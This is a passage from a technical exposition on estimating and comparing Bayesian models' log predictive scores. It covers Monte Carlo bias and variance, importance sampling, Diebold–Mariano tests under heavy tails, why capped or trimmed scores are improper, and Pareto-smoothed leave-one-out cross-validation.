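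V also depends on how the uncertainty is split between the latent variable and the noise. If the latent variance is 0.1 and the noise variance 1.9, the predictive distribution is the same as before, and an outcome at d = 6 still scores 10.266. But V falls from 465 to 1.4, because the outcome is almost equally surprising under every draw. *Evaluating Bayesian Models with Posterior Dispersion Indices* uses this kind of difference as a diagnostic. Its example is a pool in a nuclear power plant, which a model predicts will be at about 80 degrees. A high reading has a low predictive density, but its likelihood varies rapidly across plausible temperatures, so the paper describes it as reasonably well modelled though sensitive to the posterior. Measuring how the likelihood varies distinguishes that reading from one that fits equally badly for a different reason.

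### Joint scores and high dimensions

When a density is a product of k independent parts, each with its own latent value, the average squared likelihood is also a product, so the values of 1 + V multiply. One part with d = 3 has 1 + V = 5.2. Ten such parts together have 1 + V of about 14 million, and estimating the joint score with a standard error of 0.1 would take 1.4 billion draws.

The size of the test set matters in a similar way. More test data make the joint likelihood narrower, so fewer posterior draws land where it is high. In general, if r is the latent variance divided by the noise variance σ²,

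1 + V = (1 + r)/√(1 + 2r) × exp[ (d²/σ²) · r/((1 + r)(1 + 2r)) ]

The table shows how many independent draws the joint score needs for a standard error of 0.1 in a linear regression with known noise variance and a flat prior. The test inputs follow the same pattern as the training inputs, and the test data fit the forecast about as well as expected. The regression coefficients can be rotated into independent directions. In each direction, the whole test set acts as one measurement, and r is the size of the test set divided by the size of the training set.

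| Test set as a share of the training set | 1 coefficient | 10 coefficients | 100 coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 140 | 630,000 |
| 25% | 21 | 550 | 13 billion |
| 100% | 61 | 12,000 | 5 × 10²² |

Scoring the points separately takes far fewer draws. With 100 coefficients and 1,000 training points, the average V of a single test point is 100/1,000, or 0.1, so a typical point needs about ten draws regardless of the test set's size.

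Agrawal and Domke (2025), in *Understanding the difficulties of posterior predictive estimation*, study the problem in theory and in several examples. They use the signal-to-noise ratio of the plain Monte Carlo average, which is its mean divided by its standard deviation. In the notation above that is √(S/V), so a ratio of 10 corresponds to a standard error of about 0.1 nats. They prove that the ratio can fall rapidly, even when the draws come from the exact posterior, as any of these grows:

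- the mismatch between the training data and the test data
- the number of latent dimensions
- the size of the test set relative to the training set

An earlier version of the work, *Understanding and mitigating difficulties in posterior predictive evaluation* (2024), describes the decline as exponential and extends the analysis to approximate posteriors. The regression formula includes all three causes, as d, k and r.

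The third cause applies only to joint scores, in which one density covers the whole test set. When each point's density is estimated separately, adding test points doesn't make any one density harder to estimate. Mismatch and latent dimension can still affect the score for a single point. But that score often depends on the parameters only through one latent value, such as the regression line's height at the test input. In that case, the number of parameters matters only through its effect on that value's variance.

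Agrawal and Domke report estimates that were wrong by hundreds of nats even with a million draws. In the Gaussian example, a single test point would have to lie about 28 predictive standard deviations from the mean to produce an error above 200 nats. A joint score can be that wrong even when no outcome is unusual. Suppose a model has 1,000 independent latent values, each with posterior variance 1, and the test set contains one measurement of each, with noise variance 1. If the outcomes fit the forecast as expected, the exact joint score is about 1,766. None of a million draws will fit all 1,000 measurements well at once, and the estimate will typically be more than 400 nats too high. The same draws would give the 1,000 separate scores almost exactly.

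A comparison of joint scores can therefore depend more on how hard each model is to sample from than on how well it forecasts. An error of 400 nats over 1,000 points is still 0.4 nats per point, which is larger than most of the differences between models that papers report.

### How failure shows

The estimated standard error can badly understate the actual error. When √(V/S) is computed from the draws, it can't exceed 1 nat, which it reaches when a single draw supplies the entire average. Even an estimate that is 400 nats too high therefore has an estimated standard error of at most 1. Any value above about 0.3 should be treated as a sign that the approximation has broken down.

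The more useful check is how evenly the draws contribute. The fraction

(Σ Lₛ)² / (S Σ Lₛ²)

estimates 1/(1 + V). It is 1 if every draw gives the same likelihood, and 1/S if one draw dominates. In the Gaussian example its exact value is 0.87 at d = 0, 0.19 at d = 3 and 0.002 at d = 6. Authors often call this an effective sample size as well, although it measures uneven contributions and not correlation along a chain, and a set of draws can have either problem without the other.

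*Guidance for Prior Change via Density Ratio Estimation* (2026) computes the same fraction for a related task, reweighting draws from the posterior under one prior to represent the posterior under another. On its Two Moons test problem the fraction was 0.990. The two priors differed substantially over most of the parameter space, but their ratio was nearly constant where the posterior draws fell. A high fraction can mislead in the scoring problem for a similar reason. If no draw has reached the region that matters most to the estimate, the draws may all give similar values even though the estimate is wrong.

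Another sign of too few draws is a score that keeps falling as S grows. By Jensen's inequality, the expected score can only fall as draws are added to the average. Once S is large enough, the fall becomes too small to notice. In the Gaussian example with d = 12, where the outcome lies 8.5 predictive standard deviations from the mean, the fall remains obvious over a wide range of S.

| Draws | Typical estimated score |
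|---|---|
| 100 | 51 |
| 10,000 | 43 |
| 1,000,000 | 40 |
| Exact | 37.3 |

Comparing the score from half the draws with the score from all S draws is a quick test of whether S is large enough. When the Taylor approximation holds, the average difference is V/(2S), which equals the bias remaining in the score from all S draws. The difference is too noisy to be very informative for one observation, but the test works well when the difference is averaged over a test set.

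### Exact integration and quadrature

The best remedy is to integrate exactly where possible and sample only the rest. If the model has Gaussian noise and its latent value is Gaussian given the other parameters, the modeller can average the density N(y; μₛ, σₛ²) over draws of those parameters, where σₛ² includes both the latent and the noise variance. The latent value then adds no sampling error. Integrating out only part of the latent value also helps a lot. Suppose the latent value in the Gaussian example is the sum of two independent parts, each with variance ½, and the modeller integrates out one of them exactly. At d = 6, the number of draws needed for a standard error of 0.1 drops from 46,000 to about 3,700.

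Integrating over some of the unknowns exactly can't increase V, because it replaces a varying likelihood with its average. This takes algebra and works only if the model's structure allows it. When the integral has no formula but only one or two latent dimensions remain, quadrature centred on the peak of the likelihood times the posterior approximates it well.

If a joint density splits into independent factors, each factor should be averaged over the draws separately. In the example with 1,000 latent values, the exact joint density is the product of 1,000 separate averages. Estimating each average and adding up the scores avoids the 400-nat error, with the same draws and hardly any extra computation.

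### Importance sampling

If the posterior draws rarely land where the likelihood is high, the modeller can draw from somewhere else. Importance sampling takes draws from another distribution q, called the proposal, and corrects for the difference with weights:

p(y | D) ≈ (1/S) Σ p(y | θₛ) π(θₛ)/q(θₛ), with θₛ drawn from q

where π is the posterior density. The best proposal is proportional to the likelihood of the test observation times the posterior. Every term in the sum then equals the predictive density, and one draw would be enough. Nobody can normalise that proposal without already knowing the answer, but an approximation is often good enough.

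In the Gaussian example with d = 6, the ideal proposal has mean 3 and variance ½. A proposal with mean 3 and variance 1 has the right centre but is too wide, and gives V = 0.155. Moving the centre of the draws therefore cuts the number needed from 46,000 to 15.

V is infinite if the proposal is too narrow, with a variance of ¼ or less (at most half the ideal). Most runs will look stable, but occasionally a draw from the tail will get an enormous weight. Heinzel and Vitale give the general condition: the estimate's variance may diverge if the proposal's density falls off faster than the function it has to cover. A proposal that gives zero probability to part of the relevant region also biases the estimate, because that part is never sampled.

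Choosing a proposal by looking at the test outcome doesn't leak information into the forecast, because the predictive density is the same whatever the proposal. The proposal changes only the sampling error. The final estimate should use fresh draws, taken after the proposal is fixed, so that it stays unbiased.

Agrawal and Domke fit the proposal by maximising a variational stand-in for the signal-to-noise ratio. They present this more as an illustration of what is possible than as their main contribution, but the lay summary of *Understanding the difficulties of posterior predictive estimation* describes vastly better estimates for less time and compute. *Importance Weighting and Variational Inference* (2018) had found a similar benefit for posterior expectations. It fits a proposal by tightening a bound on the log of an importance-weighted average, and using that proposal for importance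 sampling at test time significantly reduced the estimation error.

The method needs a separate fitted proposal for each test point or joint test set, so it makes sense to keep it for the points that fail the checks above. It also needs the value of the posterior density, which is available for a Gaussian or variational approximation, but MCMC software can compute the density only up to a constant. Estimating that constant takes a second Monte Carlo calculation with its own error. In a Gaussian process, the modeller can often avoid this calculation by applying importance sampling to the test latent alone, because it has a known Gaussian density given each draw of the training latents.

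### Bias correction and repeated runs

Subtracting an estimate of V/(2S) from the score removes most of the bias when V/S is small. The jackknife gets the same result without a formula for V. It recomputes the score S times, leaving out a different draw each time, and combines the results:

corrected score = S × (score from all draws) − (S − 1) × (mean of the leave-one-out scores)

For the five call rates and an hour with 3 calls, the leave-one-out scores average 1.902 and the full score is 1.897, so the corrected score is 1.875. The correction of 0.022 matches V/(2S). The spread of the leave-one-out scores also gives a standard error of 0.21, as before. *Introduction to Markov Chain Monte Carlo Simulations and their Statistical Analysis* recommends the jackknife as the standard way to get error bars, and notes that computing all the leave-one-out averages takes only about S operations. If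 the draws are correlated, the jackknife should leave out blocks of the chain instead of single draws.

Researchers who train latent-variable models have studied this bias because they estimate the log probability of the training data under a model in the same way. Nowozin (2018), in *Debiasing Evidence Approximations*, showed that the bias is of order 1/K with K samples and used the jackknife to reduce it. *Importance Weighted Hierarchical Variational Inference* (2019) applies the same correction to a related estimate and reduces the bias to order 1/K², or further if the correction is repeated. The corrected estimate no longer has a guaranteed direction of bias, so a corrected NLPD may be too good on average.

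Multilevel Monte Carlo can remove the bias completely. *Efficient Debiased Evidence Estimation by Multilevel Monte Carlo Sampling* (Ishikawa and Goda, 2020) uses the idea that an estimate from infinitely many draws equals an estimate from a few draws plus a series of corrections, one for each doubling of the number of draws. Estimating those corrections without bias gives an unbiased total. Ishikawa and Goda developed the method because existing ways of removing the bias required a lot of computation. For scoring a finished model, taking more draws is usually simpler.

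None of these corrections can fix a badly estimated score. The estimated V can't exceed S, so subtracting V/(2S) changes a score by at most half a nat, which is far too little to correct an error of 14 nats.

Repeated runs with independent chains show the random error directly, including the effect of correlation within each chain. They don't show the bias, which is the same for every run of the same length. Averaging the scores of ten runs with 1,000 draws each leaves a bias of V/2,000, but pooling the 10,000 likelihoods before taking the logarithm reduces it to V/20,000.

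If the random seed changes the training run or the data split, the spread across seeds mixes those effects with the Monte Carlo error. *Scalable Logistic Gaussian Process Density Regression with Kinetic Langevin Sampling* warns that its standard deviations across seeds are neither proof of convergence nor an estimate of the predictive density's Monte Carlo error.

### Equal and sufficient draws for each model

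Since the bias is V/(2S), comparing models with different numbers of draws can favor the one with more draws. If V averages 20 over the test points, the bias is about 0.1 nats with 100 draws and 0.001 nats with 10,000.

Using the same number of draws for every model does not ensure a fair comparison, because V differs between models. A model that expresses more uncertainty about its latent values has a larger V and receives a larger penalty. The penalty is largest with a single draw, when the estimated score is the negative log-likelihood of that draw. Its expected value is the average negative log-likelihood over draws, which can favour an overconfident model over a well-calibrated one, as in the previous section's example. A plug-in forecast has V = 0 and therefore no penalty, which gives it an unfair advantage over any averaged forecast scored with too few draws.

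There are enough draws when the difference in bias and the Monte Carlo standard error of the score difference are both small compared with the gap between the models. For a gap of 0.02 nats, a tester might want the bias below 0.002, which takes 250 effective draws per unit of V. Heinzel and Vitale similarly argue that in gravitational-wave analysis, where the analyst compares many settings of one population model, only the uncertainty in the differences between log-likelihoods matters. They also give counterexamples to checking each Monte Carlo integral separately, and show that limiting the variance of the whole log-likelihood is safer. The same applies to a sum of log scores. If 1,000 scores each have an independent standard error of 0.1 nats, their total has a standard error of 3.2 nats, though their mean has one of only 0.003.

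A rough calculation with these formulas can also show that sampling bias does not explain a published difference. *Scalable Logistic Gaussian Process Density Regression with Kinetic Langevin Sampling* scored a Laplace approximation on 2,000 test rows by averaging the densities from 200 independent draws. At the same hyperparameters, the Laplace forecast was 0.12 nats worse than one that averaged 200 states from four MCMC chains. If those states were nearly independent, bias alone could produce that gap only if the average V were about 48 higher for the Laplace forecast than for the MCMC forecast. Correlation between the states would increase the MCMC forecast's bias, so the difference in V would have to be even larger. With typical values of V near 1, the bias would be about 0.0025 nats, so most of the gap probably comes from the Laplace approximation itself.

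## Deciding whether one model predicts better than another

The model with the lower NLPD on one test set may not have the lower NLPD on another. The difference between two models' scores is uncertain because the test set is finite. If the scores are estimated from posterior draws, the difference is also uncertain because the number of draws is finite. Taking more draws reduces the second error but not the first.

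In one simulated example, Cooper, Vehtari and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian cross-validation by parallel Markov chain Monte Carlo*, compared a correct regression model with one that lacked a relevant input. The data were 50 groups of five observations, and each model predicted each group from the other 49. After a few hundred iterations of the sampler, the Monte Carlo error was already small compared with the error from having only 50 groups, so longer runs would have added little.

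If the two errors are independent, the squares of their standard errors add. With a standard error of 0.022 nats from the test set and 0.005 from the draws, the total is 0.0226, and infinitely many draws would only reduce it to 0.022.

### The paired difference

Some test points are hard for every model, so the scores of two models tend to rise and fall together. Subtracting one score from the other at each point removes this shared variation. Let dₙ be the score of model A minus the score of model B at test point n, and let d̄ be the mean of these differences. If the points are independent, the standard error of d̄ is

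SE = √[ Σ (dₙ − d̄)² / (N(N − 1)) ]

Suppose two models have NLPDs of 1.40 and 1.35 on 100 test points. Each model's scores have a standard deviation of 0.7, and the correlation between them is 0.95. The variance of the differences is 0.49 + 0.49 − 2 × 0.95 × 0.49 = 0.049, so their standard deviation is 0.221 and the standard error of the mean difference is 0.022. The gap of 0.05 is 2.3 standard errors, with a 95% interval from 0.007 to 0.093. Treating the two sets of scores as independent would give a standard error of 0.099, about twice the gap, so the same gap would look like noise.

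Deshpande and colleagues use a stricter rule that ignores the pairing and calls one model better only if the intervals of two standard errors around the two scores do not overlap. In this example, a gap of 0.05 would need more than 3,100 test points to meet their rule, whereas the paired difference exceeds two standard errors with 79. Their test sets were large enough for the rule to work, but on a small test set it would miss most real differences. Published tables usually give standard errors for the separate scores, and a reader can't calculate the paired standard error from these without the pointwise scores or their correlation.

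Cooper and colleagues convert the paired difference into a probability that one model predicts better than the other by evaluating the standard normal distribution function at d̄/SE. Here, the probability that model B predicts better is 0.988. The calculation assumes that the normal approximation holds and that neither model was favoured beforehand.

The result applies to the two models as fitted. *Uncertainty in Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation Based Model Comparison* (Sivula, Magnusson and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes this comparison from the question of whether one method would do better on average over new training sets. Someone who wants to recommend a method has to repeat the fitting on several training sets, because a single test set doesn't show how the result would vary with the training data.

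Comparing many models makes it more likely that one will look better than the others by chance. If 20 models are equally good and their errors are independent, the highest-scoring one will on average appear 1.9 standard errors better than it is. Sivula and colleagues suggest comparing each model with the highest-scoring one when there are only a few, but advise against choosing directly by cross-validation when there are many. Economists use tests of "superior predictive ability", developed by White and Hansen, to check whether any of several rivals beats a benchmark, allowing for the number of rivals.

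### Dependent test points and the Diebold–Mariano test

The standard error formula assumes that the differences are independent, but in a time series, a model that does badly today often does badly tomorrow for the same reason. Week-ahead forecasts issued every day are almost certain to have correlated errors, because consecutive forecasts share six of their seven days.

The Diebold–Mariano test, which two economists introduced in 1995, replaces the ordinary variance with one that includes these correlations:

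DM = d̄ / √(v/N), with v = γ₀ + 2γ₁ + 2γ₂ + …

Here γ₀ is the variance of the differences and γₖ is the covariance between differences k steps apart. If the two models have the same expected score, DM approximately follows a standard normal distribution, so we reject equality at the 5% level when |DM| > 1.96.

Suppose the 100 differences in the example have a correlation of 0.5 from one time to the next, and the correlation halves with each further step. Then v is three times γ₀, so the standard error rises from 0.022 to 0.038 and the gap of 0.05 is only 1.3 standard errors.

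The tester has to estimate v, which is difficult with a short series. A common method, due to Newey and West, uses only the first few covariances and gives each one less weight than the one before. With 100 points, a standard rule uses four. Even if the tester knew those four covariances exactly, the method would give a standard error of 0.033 in this example, which is too small.

The test suits log scores because it doesn't require a squared-error loss or Gaussian forecast errors. *Ensemble distributional forecasting for insurance loss reserving* (2022) uses it on log scores for this reason, but cites evidence that the test tends to favour simpler benchmark models. The score differences must have a stable mean and correlations that fade quickly, as *Proper scoring rules for evaluating asymmetry in density forecasting* (2020) explains. That paper cites a finding that slowly fading correlation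 is the most common obstacle to using the test on economic data. A plot of the running total of the differences will often reveal an unstable mean, such as when one model gained its whole advantage during a single recession.

Test points that come in groups need a similar correction. If 20 people each contribute 50 trials, the tester can average the differences within each person and compute the standard error from the 20 averages. Treating the 1,000 trials as independent would usually make the standard error too small.

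### When the normal approximation fails

The normal approximation relies on the test set containing a fair sample of the score differences between the models, including rare large ones. Suppose model A scores 0.02 nats better than model B on 99% of points and 5 nats worse on the other 1%. Model B is better by 0.03 nats on average. But a test set of 100 points has a 37% chance of containing none of the rare cases, and then A will appear slightly better on every point, with an estimated standard error close to zero.

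A more serious failure occurs when the score differences have infinite variance. A distribution has tail index κ if the probability of exceeding a large value x falls roughly as x^(−κ), and its variance is infinite if κ is below 2. A Gaussian log score contains the squared error, and squaring a variable halves its tail index. If the outcomes follow a Student-t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, which has tail index 3, the Gaussian's score has tail index 1.5. With 4 degrees of freedom, the score's tail index is exactly 2 and its variance is still infinite. The difference between two models' scores can still have finite variance, because the squared outcome cancels if both forecasts are Gaussian with the same width. It remains if the widths differ or one forecast has heavier tails.

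*Heavy Tails and Predictive Ability Testing* (Frederiksen, Matsui and Pedersen, 2026) simulates such differences with a true mean of zero, so a 5% test should reject equality 5% of the time. The table gives the rejection rate, in percent, with 1,000 points. In the lopsided case, 90% of the extreme values fall on one side.

| Tail index | Diebold–Mariano, balanced tails | Diebold–Mariano, lopsided tails | Subsampling, lopsided tails |
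|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | 7.6 | 8.0 | 4.6 |
| 1.5 | 6.8 | 18.0 | 8.3 |
| 1.3 | 6.1 | 35.2 | 15.3 |
| 1.1 | 4.9 | 71.2 | 50.4 |

The lopsided case is more relevant to log scores because, when a Gaussian forecast is compared with a heavier-tailed one, every extreme outcome counts against the Gaussian. More data hardly helps the ordinary test, which still rejected 70.6% of the time with 100,000 points and a tail index of 1.1.

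The last column shows a method Frederiksen and colleagues recommend instead. It computes a similar statistic on every run of about 1.5√N consecutive points (47 when N is 1,000) and takes the critical values from the spread of the results. It needs no estimate of the variance or the tail index, and it does improve with more data. At a tail index of 1.1, its rejection rate fell to 15.1% with 100,000 points.

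The choice of test changed the conclusion in a comparison of forecasts of exchange-rate risk in emerging markets, scored with a quantile loss. By the ordinary test, a model with changing volatility beat all nine of its rivals. With subsampling, none of the more sophisticated models was significantly better than simple forecasts based on a rolling window of past data.

### How one outcome can decide a comparison

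A single surprising outcome can have a large effect even when every variance is finite. The table compares a standard Gaussian forecast with a Student-t forecast that has 4 degrees of freedom and unit scale.

| Distance from the centre | Gaussian | Student-t |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.919 | 0.981 |
| 3 | 5.419 | 3.927 |
| 5 | 13.419 | 5.933 |
| 10 | 50.919 | 9.126 |

If the outcomes are standard normal, the Gaussian forecast is better by 0.046 nats on average. On a single outcome 10 units from the mean, it is worse by 41.8 nats, which is about as much as it gains from 900 ordinary outcomes.

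A test set might contain 499 ordinary outcomes and one at a distance of 10. If the ordinary outcomes behave as expected, the Gaussian leads on them by an average of 0.046 nats, which is more than five times the standard error of 0.008. Adding the last outcome puts the Gaussian behind by an average of 0.037 nats, which is less than half the new standard error of 0.084.

An outlier inflates the variance of the differences as well as their mean, so the standard error also grows. If one difference is much larger than all the others combined, the absolute value of d̄/SE is close to 1, however large that difference is. One outlier can therefore reverse a ranking or hide a real difference between the models, but it can't produce a significant result by itself.

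This may explain a simulation result in *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015). The outcomes came from a heavy-tailed distribution. One forecast was a standard normal, and the other was an equal mixture of the standard normal and the heavy-tailed distribution. The mixture is the better forecast, and the log score penalises the normal forecast severely for extreme outcomes. Yet Diebold–Mariano tests on 100 outcomes favoured the mixture more often with CRPS than with the log score.

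Forecasters disagree about whether one outcome should affect the score so much. Some think the Gaussian's score is fair because it assigned a probability of about 1.5 × 10⁻²³ to an outcome at least that extreme, and one occurred. The Student-t forecast gave the same event a probability of about 1 in 1,800, which makes it unremarkable in a test set of 500. Someone who used the Gaussian to price insurance or set a safety margin would have been badly misled, and 499 good forecasts of ordinary days would have done little to offset the harm.

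The opposing view is that the ranking then depends on a part of the forecast that nobody chose carefully or could check. A modeller often picks a Gaussian for convenience and has no data ten standard deviations out. The penalty's size is also largely arbitrary, since an outlier 20 standard deviations out would have scored 201 nats instead of 51. And the outlier may be a recording error, such as a misplaced decimal point. Cooper and colleagues accept that other scoring rules can give more stable results, but add that these rules have less statistical power.

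The first view is stronger if the outcome is real and the forecast's users rely on its tails. If they care only about ordinary days, the log score measures something they don't need, and a score such as CRPS may suit them better.

Two checks show whether a comparison depends on a few points. One is to plot the differences dₙ, in time order or against the forecast mean, and look for isolated spikes. The other is to recompute the mean difference and its standard error without the largest few differences. If the ranking changes, the report should give both results and describe the points responsible, because the original ranking then depends on how the models handled those points. Any outcome found to be a recording error should be corrected or removed for every model.

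### Why capped and trimmed scores can mislead

Building the second check into the score, by capping each point's score at some maximum or dropping the worst few per cent, can make the score improper.

Suppose an event has a probability of 0.01 and the tester caps scores at 5 nats. An honest forecaster, who reports 0.01, scores 4.605 when the event happens and 0.010 when it doesn't, for an average of 0.056. A forecaster who calls the event impossible scores the capped 5 when it happens and zero otherwise, for an average of 0.050. The dishonest forecast gets the better (lower) average, even though the cap never affects the honest forecaster's score.

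With a cap of c nats, a model improves its expected score by rounding a small probability down to zero whenever that probability is below about e^(−(c − 1)). This threshold is 1.8% for a cap of 5 nats and about 1 in 8,000 for a cap of 10. A high cap therefore distorts the average only slightly, but it removes the incentive to distinguish rare events from impossible ones, and that incentive is a main reason for using the log score.

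Trimming has the same fault. If the tester drops each forecaster's worst 2% of scores and the event happens 1% of the time, the average leaves out every point where it happened. The honest forecaster then scores 0.010 and the forecaster who called the event impossible scores zero. Dropping all test points with extreme outcomes also rewards forecasts that give those outcomes no probability. The tester can safely exclude points by a rule that uses only information available before the outcome, such as a sensor's fault warning.

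A modeller who worries about outliers can change the forecast instead of the score. Mixing 99% of the Gaussian with 1% of the Student-t distribution raises the score of an ordinary outcome by at most 0.010 nats, and lowers the score of an outcome at distance 10 from 50.9 to 13.7 nats. The score remains proper because it applies to the forecast the modeller issued. The modeller must choose the mixture before seeing the test outcomes.

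### Scoring a model without a held-out set

With only 50 or 100 observations, a modeller may be unwilling to set any aside for testing. But scoring the model on the data used to fit it overestimates how well it will predict new data, as the earlier regression example showed. Gelman and colleagues note that this happens on average even if the model is correct and its parameters came from the prior.

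For a Bayesian model whose observations are independent given θ, the optimism has a simple form. Write y₋ᵢ for all the data except observation yᵢ. Adding yᵢ to the data multiplies the posterior by its likelihood. As a result,

p(yᵢ | y) = p(yᵢ | y₋ᵢ) × (1 + V)

where p(yᵢ | y) is the density from the posterior that includes yᵢ, and V is the relative variance of its likelihood under the posterior that excludes it. V is never negative, so every fitted observation scores at least as well as it would have if the modeller had left it out. The advantage is log(1 + V) nats, which is largest for the observations that most influence the fit.

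Leave-one-out cross-validation removes this advantage by scoring each observation under a posterior fitted to the others. Done directly, this takes as many fits as there are observations. But a single fit to all the data contains the information needed. By Bayes' rule,

p(θ | y) = p(θ | y₋ᵢ) p(yᵢ | θ) / p(yᵢ | y₋ᵢ)

Dividing both sides by the likelihood p(yᵢ | θ) gives

p(θ | y) / p(yᵢ | θ) = p(θ | y₋ᵢ) / p(yᵢ | y₋ᵢ)

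Now integrate over θ. On the left is the posterior mean of 1/p(yᵢ | θ). On the right, the posterior p(θ | y₋ᵢ) integrates to one, leaving 1/p(yᵢ | y₋ᵢ). The leave-one-out density is therefore the inverse of the posterior mean of 1/likelihood:

p(yᵢ | y₋ᵢ) ≈ 1 / [ (1/S) Σₛ 1/p(yᵢ | θₛ) ]

This is the harmonic mean used earlier, which raised the score for the hour with 3 calls from 1.897 to 2.143. The draw of 1 call an hour has the lowest likelihood of the five draws of the call rate, and it supplies 38% of the total weight.

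The formula is a form of importance sampling in which each draw has weight 1/p(yᵢ | θₛ). Margossian (2026) derives the same weights in the lecture notes *STAT 547* but uses them to average the log-likelihoods, which gives 2.278 in this example. This average does not estimate the leave-one-out score because it repeats the mistake of taking the logarithm before averaging over draws.

### Why the weights can have infinite variance

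The largest weights go to parameter values that a posterior fitted to yᵢ rarely produces, so a few draws in the tail can dominate the estimate.

A Gaussian example shows when the variance of the weight becomes infinite. Suppose the measurement noise has a known variance of 1, and the posterior for the latent value f, fitted to all the data, is Gaussian with variance v. The weight grows as exp((yᵢ − f)²/2), while the density of f falls as exp(−f²/(2v)). The mean squared weight is finite only if v is below ½, so the variance is infinite when yᵢ determines f at least as precisely as all the other data combined.

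In a linear regression with a flat prior and known noise, the same share is the observation's leverage. The leverages add up to the number of coefficients, so with 10 coefficients and 50 observations they average 0.2. An observation with unusual inputs can have a leverage well above 0.5.

### Pareto smoothing and when to refit

Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry (2015), in *Practical Bayesian model evaluation using leave-one-out cross-validation and WAIC*, make the estimate more stable by smoothing the largest weights. For each observation, their method has these steps:

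1. Compute the weight 1/p(yᵢ | θₛ) for every draw.
2. Fit a generalised Pareto distribution, a standard model for the tail beyond a high threshold, to the largest 20% of the weights.
3. Replace those weights, in order of size, with the values expected from the fitted distribution.
4. Cap any weight that exceeds S^(3/4) times the average.
5. Average the likelihoods with the new weights and take minus the logarithm.

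This cap applies to the weights, not the scores, so it adds some bias to the estimate but doesn't change what the score rewards. The details vary between versions. *Yes, but Did It Work?* (2018) smooths the largest S/5 or 3√S weights, whichever is fewer, and caps them at the largest raw weight. With S = 4,000 draws, that is about 190 weights instead of 800. *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry, 2015) presents the technique for importance sampling in general and reports smaller errors than with raw or only truncated weights.

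The shape parameter k of the fitted distribution is also a diagnostic. A larger k means a heavier tail, and the weights have finite moments only up to order 1/k. In the Gaussian example above, k equals v, the share of the information about f that comes from yᵢ.

| Estimated k | Raw weights | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Finite variance | Use the estimate |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | Infinite variance, finite mean | Usually still accurate |
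| 0.7 to 1 | Infinite variance, slow convergence | Refit without the observation |
| Above 1 | No finite mean | Refit without the observation |

If only a few observations have a k above 0.7, the modeller can refit the model once for each. If there are many, K-fold cross-validation takes less work, splitting the data into, say, ten parts and predicting each part from a fit to the other nine. Each fit uses a tenth less data, so the scores slightly understate how well the model predicts. Cooper and colleagues ran all the refits at once on a graphics processor and found that this can take about as long as one ordinary fit.

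A high k can also indicate a problem with the model. Vehtari and colleagues analysed 21 days of data from a plant that oxidises ammonia to nitric acid. With Gaussian noise, k for the last day was close to 1, and much of the uncertainty in the total score came from that day. Replacing the Gaussian noise with Student-t noise reduced both k and the estimation error, because the unusual day then had less influence on the fit. In a model of leukaemia survival, k for one patient stayed above 1 however long the sampler ran, and the estimate for that patient did not converge.

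WAIC, the widely applicable information criterion, takes the score on the fitted data and penalizes each observation by the posterior variance of its log-likelihood. It approaches the leave-one-out score as the data grow, but Vehtari and colleagues prefer Pareto smoothing because it is more robust with weak priors or influential observations. They distrust WAIC when any of those variances exceeds 0.4.

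### The uncertainty of a leave-one-out comparison

Two models' leave-one-out scores can be compared by taking the difference at each observation, as with a held-out set. The standard error of the mean difference is less reliable, though, because each observation helps to predict all the others, so the differences are not independent. In general, no estimator of the mean's variance is unbiased.

Sivula and colleagues simulated thousands of data sets from a linear regression and compared two models, one of which had an extra input. They found that the normal approximation works badly when the models make very similar predictions, when the data contain outliers that neither model accounts for, or when there are fewer than about 100 observations. With similar models or few observations, the standard error was usually too small.

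More data do not always fix the first problem. If the extra input has no effect, the error of the comparison stays skewed however large the data set. When the noise level is known and correct, the needlessly large model still gets the better leave-one-out score in about 16% of data sets. Sivula and colleagues note that choosing the wrong model then reduces predictive performance only slightly. Someone who wants to know whether the input matters can learn more from the posterior of its coefficient.

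Outliers are harder to handle because they can bias the estimated difference itself. A Bayesian bootstrap, which reweights the observed differences at random, did no better than the normal approximation in these experiments. Sivula and colleagues recommend checking and improving the models before comparing them.

### Time series and grouped data

As with a held-out set, the data to leave out depend on the prediction task. The modeller leaves out all later data to test forecasts of the future, and whole groups to test predictions about new people or schools. When the data come from a dependent process and the direction of prediction does not matter, the modeller can leave out a block around each point that is long enough to remove the dependence. Gelman and colleagues mention this method as h-block cross-validation.

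Predicting for a new group also changes the predictive density. For a new observation in an existing group, each posterior draw contains a value for that group's effect. A new group has no such value, so for each posterior draw, Gelman and colleagues sample one from the population distribution that the draw implies.

Importance sampling often fails when a whole group is left out, because each weight is the inverse of the product of the omitted observations' likelihoods. Suppose a group effect has variance 1 before we see the group's data, and the group has five observations with noise variance 1. Leaving out one observation gives a Pareto k of 0.17, which is safe. Leaving out all five gives 0.83, so the modeller has to refit the model. Leaving out whole groups also gives fewer independent scores, and Sivula and colleagues expect the reliability of a joint leave-group-out comparison to depend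 on the number of groups rather than the number of observations.

It is sometimes unclear which unit of data to leave out in cross-validation. Montcho, Rue and colleagues (2026), in *Cross Validation for the log Gaussian Cox Process*, consider maps of events such as earthquakes or wildfires, where the empty areas are also data. Removing single events would discard only part of the information, so they leave out whole regions and score the joint forecast for each, including where no events occurred. Instead of refitting the model for each region, they approximate the posterior that would result from removing that region's contribution to the likelihood.
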